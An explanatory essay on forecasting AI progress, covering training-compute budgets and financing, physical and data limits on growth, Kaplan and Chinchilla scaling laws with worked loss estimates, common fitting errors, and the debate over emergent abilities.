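Compute per dollar also varies over time. *Trends in AI* describes it as nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. For companies that rent chips, it also depends on demand, which affects rental prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026. After that rise, a company renting the same type of chip as a year before would have to spend 6.5 times as much to get 5 times the compute. The amount of training compute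 a budget yields also depends on the type of training, and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of at most 20% in reinforcement learning.

### Funding, commitments and capital spending

News about AI companies' finances rarely gives the spending figure needed to estimate training compute. Funding rounds measure what investors put in, which a company may not spend for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

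Commitments are even harder to interpret. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total for Anthropic, but other reports give $518 billion and $807 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the last two are not comparable because $518 billion is a ten-year minimum from an earlier confidential document, while $807 billion combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic redacted its own total, part of which falls due between 2031 and 2045. A more useful number for a forecast is Tom's Hardware's estimate that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

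Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of this money pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the rest buys chips that never train a leading model. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI only 10–15%. These shares include the compute they use to answer users' questions.

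Adding up the headline figures overstates the total, because it counts some of the money more than once. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing. A dollar from Amazon can therefore count as funding for Anthropic, return to Amazon as payment for cloud services, and then help pay for a new data centre.

### Two early forecasts

This arithmetic can help predict how long growth in training compute will last. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI argued that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018. Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

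*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected the cost of the largest training run by assuming that its compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. It started from Google's advertised prices, at which 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP cost about $450. On these assumptions, the largest run would cost more than the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027, because the run's compute would still be doubling every 3.4 months.

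Lohn and Musser also calculated that, by the end of 2025, a single model that kept to the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken.

They were right. The table extends the trend from their figures and compares it with later estimates of what developers used.

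| Model | Released | FLOP on the 3.4-month trend | Estimated FLOP | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 80x |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 4.5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 900x |

A budget calculation can show that a growth rate has to end without showing what rate will replace it. Extrapolating OpenAI's trend to 2025 would have given an estimate of training compute that was wrong by almost a factor of 1,000. A reader of Lohn and Musser who expected growth in compute to fade away would also have been wrong, since it continued at 5x a year.

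Their estimate for GPT-4 was much closer. They imagined it as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and used OpenAI's scaling equations to calculate that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $200 million. Epoch AI later estimated that the real GPT-4 used about half that much compute.

By the same affordability test, today's trend can continue for longer. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4, the largest known run, at about $500 million. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.4x a year, it reaches 1% of US output, or about $330 billion, in late 2030. The money would run short sooner, because somebody has to buy the chips before the run starts.

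### Why spending moves in jumps

An average growth rate doesn't show long flat periods. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as earlier models, and for almost two years afterwards most leading models used a similar amount or less. In a follow-up on the economics of larger models, CSET interpreted slower growth as an early sign that diminishing returns were reducing demand for these models.

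In early 2025, Ege Erdil argued in an essay for Epoch AI that the pause was weak evidence of diminishing returns, because there were practical reasons to expect a pause. A training run lasts a few months, but the chips last a few years, so buying the cluster costs about ten times as much as the run. A $300 million run needs at least $3 billion of equipment. Developers that rent computing have to persuade a cloud company to make this investment, and the cloud company may first want to see good results from a smaller model. Then it has to build the data centre. Even xAI, which moved unusually fast, needed four months to get 100,000 chips running.

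Each tenfold increase in training compute also takes hardware and software engineering, and runs often fail. Waiting lets a company use better training methods. If these double training efficiency every five months, which is at the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, efficiency rises tenfold in about 17 months. A company that starts a huge run today therefore risks having it overtaken by a cheaper one next year. Until a large new run is expected to bring a big enough improvement, the company gets more from using its compute for experiments and for serving customers.

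Many of these delays affect all developers at about the same time, so training compute can stall across the industry and then jump, which is roughly what happened. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times as much as GPT-4. The increase averaged about 4x a year over the 23 months between the two releases, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Someone measuring the trend in late 2024 would have found almost no growth, while measuring from late 2024 to early 2025 would have shown very rapid growth.

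A weakness of Erdil's explanation is that it would fit almost any pause shorter than a few years. Later evidence was also mixed. The largest runs did grow again, but Epoch AI found that two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models had still used less than three times its compute. The most expensive model is often not the best one, so a forecast of training compute should specify which one it covers.

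### Limits on further growth

Apart from the supply of training text, construction is the limit we can see furthest ahead. *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies have to start now on the sites where they want to train models in 2029. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

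If Meta trained a model on all of Hyperion for nine months at 25% utilisation, it could use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 40 times as many as Grok 4 needed. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the time such a run finished, or 4.5 × 10²⁸ at 4x a year. The largest planned site therefore falls short of the trend on its own. Developers could make up some of the difference by using less precise arithmetic, which is faster, or by training one model across several sites.

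Training runs have grown longer by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile, and the trend reaches that length around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, growth in training compute falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

Electricity becomes a problem at a larger scale. Epoch AI considers a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. With the same nine months and 25% utilisation, that run would take the equivalent of about 34 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the 2030 run would need about 38 gigawatts, though later chips will use less power for the same work. Grid connections are already in dispute. In June 2026,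 according to IBTimes UK, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names two bottlenecks in chip production for 2025, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

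So far, the leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. OpenAI's president has said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's stock tripled each year, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

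After that, they can only grow as fast as the total. To sustain growth of 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise compute would grow more slowly, which would also affect forecasts of time horizons. It would still grow, because even a constant budget adds new chips every year and the chips keep improving.

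Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It traces nearly $50 billion of loans for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. However, most of these loans depend on promises from Broadcom and Google, which supply the chips, to cover losses if the payments stop. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. The big cloud companies have less room to help than before, since their capital spending is on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*.

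Revenue eventually has to repay the loans. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute costs were 4 times as high, so revenue was not limiting its spending. That could change as new capacity arrives. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and its five largest compute deals will cost more than twice as much per year as it was earning in the second quarter. After covering those deals, Anthropic would still need its revenue to grow about 3.4x a year to keep its training compute on the 5x trend without borrowing more or spending a larger share of revenue on compute.

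## Predicting the loss of a larger model

Once a forecaster has an estimate of training compute, a scaling law can turn it into a loss. The best-known early laws came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of the kind behind the GPT models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For compute *C*, the law was:

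loss = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

The constant *C*₀ is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% regardless of the starting compute. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%.

Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of flattening at the upper end. They cannot hold forever, because the formula approaches a loss of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" has many reasonable endings. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to flatten eventually, but their formula has no term for this.

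### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added that term. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, or irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal model because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set the scale of these penalties, while α and β determine how fast they shrink. Together the two penalties make up the reducible loss. (*A* and β have nothing to do with the same letters in the research equation.)

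Training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*, because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with the usual estimate. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β, because shifting a little compute between parameters and tokens then no longer reduces it.

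Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The formula is now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law.

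### A tenfold step from GPT-4

The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula and got coefficients that matched the data better. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause of the error. Their fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them.

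| Coefficient | Published value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

To predict the effect of ten times GPT-4's compute, a forecaster can start from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, find the best *N* and *D*, and add the two penalties. If *N* and *D* stay at their best values, the reducible loss is proportional to *C*^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). γ is 0.155 with the published coefficients and 0.178 with the corrected ones.

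| | Published coefficients | Corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 204 billion parameters | 445 billion parameters |
| Best amount of text | 16.4 trillion tokens | 7.5 trillion tokens |
| Reducible loss | 0.130 | 0.084 |
| Total loss | 1.823 | 1.901 |
| Reducible loss at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.091 | 0.055 |
| Total loss at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.784 | 1.873 |
| Fall in reducible loss | 30% | 34% |
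| Fall in total loss | 2.1% | 1.5% |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that further training could remove, but only about 2% of the total, because most of the loss at this scale is the floor, which training can't remove. With the published coefficients, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 16.1% to 16.8%. Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, predicts an 11% fall in the loss for the same increase in compute.

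The correction makes the reducible loss fall faster, but the predicted gain is smaller, at 0.028 instead of 0.039, because the higher floor leaves less loss to remove. At small scale the two versions are almost identical, and both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Their predictions diverge only when a forecaster extends them far beyond most of the data.

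OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much text it trained on, so the table describes a hypothetical model with GPT-4's compute. The coefficients also depend on DeepMind's training text and how DeepMind split it into tokens. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's internal code is far below both values of *E*, which is possible because code is more predictable than most prose. An outsider can use the form of the formula for OpenAI's models, and perhaps the exponents as a rough guide, but cannot reuse the values of *E*.

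### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

Companies can fit the formula to their own models, and OpenAI did this for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured each model's loss on internal code that they had kept out of the training data, and fitted:

loss = *aC*^*b* + *c*

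Here *c* is the floor and *b* is negative. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run, and reports that it was highly accurate. The extrapolation covered about the same increase in compute as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI published the prediction only after it knew the result, so outsiders have to trust its account, and the prediction concerns a single run. It is still the best evidence that a developer can accurately predict the loss of a very large model before paying to train it.

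Loss seems unusually easy to predict across such a large gap in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, 2025) could reliably forecast how often a model would solve maths problems only when their fit included models within about a factor of 100 of that model's compute.

OpenAI's researchers had a great advantage over outsiders extrapolating from the GPT series, because they knew GPT-4's design, training data and planned compute, and could train as many small models as they needed with the same recipe. Outsiders have only one model per recipe, so a line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 mixes the effect of scale with the effects of changes in data and methods.

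Even a change in how a developer divides its compute between model size and training text can shift the trend line. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute at GPT-2's scale, and four times as much at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. GPT-3 and PaLM trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A trend fitted to models like these would have underestimated the next model if its developer had switched to Chinchilla's split.

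Outsiders also lacked the losses until November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart of them but would like the horizontal axis to show training FLOP instead of dates. Without the training FLOP figures, nobody outside OpenAI can fit a scaling law to its models directly.

A developer's own forecast can also fail if the training recipe changes between models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note by a practitioner, points out that the clear scaling law applies to models trained on a fixed mixture of data and to their loss on that same mixture. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on other kinds of text ran roughly parallel to the loss on the training text, which helps explain why OpenAI could use code as its test, but their models were all trained on the same mixture. If the next model is trained on twice as much code, its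 loss on code may fall for reasons that the developer could not have learned from earlier runs.

### How fits go wrong

A forecast can fail badly even with perfect measurements. Suppose the corrected Chinchilla formula is exactly true, but a forecaster who does not know it trains three models with 2 × 10¹⁹, 2 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their losses are 2.80, 2.47 and 2.25. The forecaster fits a power law with no floor through the smallest and largest models. Its exponent is 0.047, and it misses the middle model's loss by less than 2%. At GPT-4's compute, it predicts a loss of 1.45. The true formula gives 1.90, with a floor of 1.82 that no model could get below.

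The exponent in this example is close to Kaplan's 0.050. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report an exponent of about 0.05. Studies that cover similar ranges of compute can all get the same number by making the same omission, so their agreement does not show that the exponent is right. The fit needs to either include a floor or use runs close enough to the target that leaving it out does not matter.

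Small models can also differ from large ones in ways that have nothing to do with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had underestimated the value of extra text because it planned every run for the same length. A run normally takes smaller learning steps towards its end, so stopping a long run early gives a worse loss than planning a short one. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and found three other causes:

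- Kaplan's team did not count the compute in the last layer of the network, which is a large share of the total in a small model.
- The warm-up period, in which a run gradually increases its learning steps, was too long for small models.
- The team did not adjust its optimiser settings to the size of each model.

After correcting these, Porian and colleagues got almost the same law as Hoffmann's team. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) supports part of this account, since simulating Chinchilla's law under the conditions of Kaplan's study reproduces Kaplan's coefficients. The details that Porian's team corrected are minor in any one small run, but extrapolation magnifies their effect. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model is about 155 times as large under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times as large under Chinchilla's.

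The fitting itself adds errors. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have needed about 600,000 training runs, but the team probably had fewer than 500. The published coefficients also showed a visible sign of error. They implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla and their other two methods supported that choice.

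Anyone fitting such a law also has to decide which runs to include. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on very little text for their size because the formula did not describe them well. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in the best model size at large budgets, and warned that their power law might still recommend models that are too big. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can change a paper's conclusions. Most of the papers omitted details needed to repeat the work.

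*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Chinchilla's main results hold even when the models' parameter counts are off by up to 15.2%. The advice to increase model size and training text together is therefore fairly safe. Predicting a loss far outside the range of the data is much less safe. A good check is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and see whether it predicts their losses.

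### The cost of each further gain

A 2% lower loss seems a small gain for ten times the compute, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor each year but don't change the exponent.

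The figure of a million depends on using the total loss. With Chinchilla's formula, no amount of compute could halve GPT-4's total loss, because more than half of it is irreducible. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute with the published coefficients and about 49 times with the corrected ones, both less than a full GPT generation. Returns still diminish in absolute terms. With the published coefficients, three successive tenfold increases in compute from GPT-4 reduce the loss by 0.039, 0.027 and 0.019. Neither the total nor the reducible loss measures usefulness, so neither can show whether the improvement is worth the extra compute.

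Lu (2026) replies in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of operations, and the resources needed to perform them also depend on how efficiently a developer can do so. Progress can therefore continue despite diminishing returns if chips and methods keep improving. Ord accepts that progress has been impressive over time, even if it is poor per unit of resources. He adds that the financial value of AI may rise much faster than its technical scores.

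A small gain can be worth a lot if it crosses a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* makes this point about the computing used to answer questions, where a $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query could not. The same could be true of training if a slightly lower loss let a model finish a job it otherwise couldn't.

Ord's argument does not change the predicted loss, but it makes the forecast depend more on continued growth in spending. If training compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and the reducible loss falls by 22–25% a year. If growth slowed to 2x a year, the same increase would take more than three years.

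### The supply of text

These calculations assume that developers can find enough text. With the corrected coefficients, the best amount of training text rises from 7.5 trillion tokens at GPT-4's compute to about 23 trillion at ten times that compute. For the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, it would be about 670 trillion.

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in December 2024 that pretraining in its familiar form would end because computing power keeps growing while the supply of internet data does not.

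The date when the supply of text runs out depends heavily on the coefficients. The optimal amount of training text reaches 300 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP (about 80 times the compute of Grok 4) with the corrected coefficients, but at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (eight times) with the published ones. If training compute grows 5x a year, the difference is about 17 months. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the formula's optimum because a smaller model is cheaper to run, which would use up the supply sooner.

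A shortage of text would slow progress gradually. The table uses the corrected coefficients to compare a developer that always finds enough new text with one that is limited to 7.5 trillion tokens and can only make its model larger.

| Training compute | Reducible loss with enough new text | Reducible loss with no new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.055 | 0.060 |
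| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.024 | 0.045 |

The shortage of text removes little of the benefit of extra compute at the first tenfold step but most of it by the third, because the penalty for limited text stays at 0.041 however large the model becomes. A forecaster who looked only at the first step could easily conclude that the shortage didn't matter.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which delays the shortage but does not remove it. *Scaling Laws*, a set of lecture notes, summarises work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the value of repeated text declines predictably. Beyond some point, extra compute helps more when used for a larger model than for another pass through the data.

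Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, has no fixed supply. It is most promising where a computer can check the result, as with code or formal proofs. Elsewhere, the generated text may contain the model's mistakes or repeat its training data. Synthetic text also makes the forecast harder, because a trillion generated tokens may not reduce the loss as much as a trillion human-written ones. The old values of *B* and β would then no longer apply, and the developer would have to estimate new ones from small training runs.

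The evidence so far does not show that pretraining has stopped working. OpenAI's published losses continued to fall after Sutskever's talk, and Raschka takes them as support for his view that pretraining has not plateaued. But the falling losses do not show that human text remained plentiful. We do not know what OpenAI trained on, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from new human text, synthetic data or better methods.

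### The unknown floor

If the loss starts to fall more slowly, it may be nearing its floor, with little left to remove. Scaling may instead be failing for another reason, such as poor data or a training fault, in which case the loss could still fall much further. A single small improvement is compatible with either explanation.

With three models from the same recipe, each using ten times the compute of the one before, a forecaster can at least estimate the floor. Call the last loss *L*₃, the first fall *d*₁ and the second fall *d*₂. If the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each time, then:

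*E* = *L*₃ − *d*₂²/(*d*₁ − *d*₂)

The published Chinchilla coefficients give losses of 1.8233, 1.7843 and 1.7571 for GPT-4's compute and the next two tenfold steps. From these losses, the formula correctly returns a floor of about 1.69. If the last loss were just 0.003 higher, a change of less than 0.2%, the estimated floor would be 1.72, and if it were 0.003 lower, the floor would be 1.65. The estimate of how much loss is left to remove would therefore range from 0.04 to 0.10.

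More runs help, but even Besiroglu and colleagues' 240 runs left a standard error of 0.03 on *E*, the loss floor. That is about as large as the whole improvement their coefficients predict from ten times GPT-4's compute. Near the data, the other coefficients partly offset an error in *E*, so a forecast one step ahead can be more accurate than the estimate of *E*, but this offset doesn't help predict where progress will finally stop.

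The floor also differs between kinds of text, so a model with a low loss on one kind may still have much to learn about another. A developer can investigate a flattening curve by training small models on better data or with a different method. If their losses are lower than the old data and method would give, the old data or method was at least partly responsible for the flattening. Outsiders usually have to wait for later models to find out. Since the losses of OpenAI's models on its code fell much faster after February 2026 than before, the earlier slow decline was probably not due to the floor, unless some of that code had leaked into the training data.

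## Predicting what a larger model will be able to do

Even with an accurate forecast of the loss, we can't tell which tasks the next model will complete. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, ten times GPT-4's compute lowers the loss by only 0.028 per token. But the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so over 100 tokens this improvement makes the passage about 16 times as likely. The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. If a model improves mainly on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right, its average loss barely changes but its test scores can rise a lot.

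Scores cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%, so forecasters usually expect them to follow an S-curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The standard S-curve becomes a straight line if we convert the success rate *p* to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to a model's log-odds of success. The table applies this to three tests of different difficulty.

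| Test | Score now | With 10x compute | With 100x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 19% | 51% |
| Medium | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Average | 50% | 67% | 82% |

The first tenfold step brings the same underlying progress on all three tests, but it looks like a breakthrough only on the medium one. On the hard test the model still fails four times out of five, and on the easy test it had almost no room to improve.

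A gain of four percentage points can still matter in practice. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, the improvement on the easy test raises the chance of finishing it from 36% to about 80%.

An S-curve can also make steady progress look sudden. For example, a success rate of 0.1% could rise to 0.4%, 2% and 8% over three tenfold increases in scale, and then to 29%, 64% and 89% over the next three. The first increase would be too small to detect on a test with 100 questions.

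The figure of 1.5 is only an example, and the real figure varies widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests, so we can calculate how far the log-odds moved.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% | 34.9 | 2.2 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 96.3% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
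| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 85.5% | 95.3% | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 87.5% | 5.9 | 0.5 |

HumanEval has the second-largest gain in points but the second-smallest in log-odds. A forecaster who applied one test's rate of improvement to another could be wrong by a factor of four. Part of the GSM8K gain also came from OpenAI including some of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data. All six gains reflect everything that changed between the two models, not only compute.

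Multiple-choice tests need a correction because guessing earns points. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Rescaling the scores so that random guessing counts as zero changes GPT-4's gain on MMLU from 1.0 to 1.1. The correction matters much more for weak models, whose scores may come almost entirely from lucky guesses.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

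Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it. GPT-3 models began to solve three-digit addition problems at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models did no better than guessing at about 10²² FLOP but much better at 3–5 × 10²³. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

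Some techniques also worked only above a certain scale. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers to maths problems only if it had been trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Teaching models to follow instructions made those trained with up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP worse at new tasks, but improved those trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from teaching instructions to smaller models with a different design, so these thresholds are not fixed.

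The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat trend can mislead. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame and suggested trying a different kind of network. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which later beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no major change of design.

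Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model's errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is the chance of getting one right, raised to the tenth power.

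| Chance that each token is correct | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model in this example improves steadily by one measure but seems to gain an ability suddenly by the other. Addition is similar. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers found that larger models got more and more of the digits right, which suggests that the ability to add develops gradually.

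Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. For six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores had not risen. But they thought the scoring method could explain only part of the pattern, because sudden improvements also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. They also could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

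Later work supports the view that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. They used accuracy and two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct option. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

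A continuous measure can still be flat at first, because a model that cannot tell four options apart gives each a probability of about 25%, and this changes only when it starts to recognise the right one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends both on whether a measure is continuous and on how it relates to guessing and to real mastery of the task. Du and colleagues' result suggests forecasting from the loss that models have reached instead of from their size.

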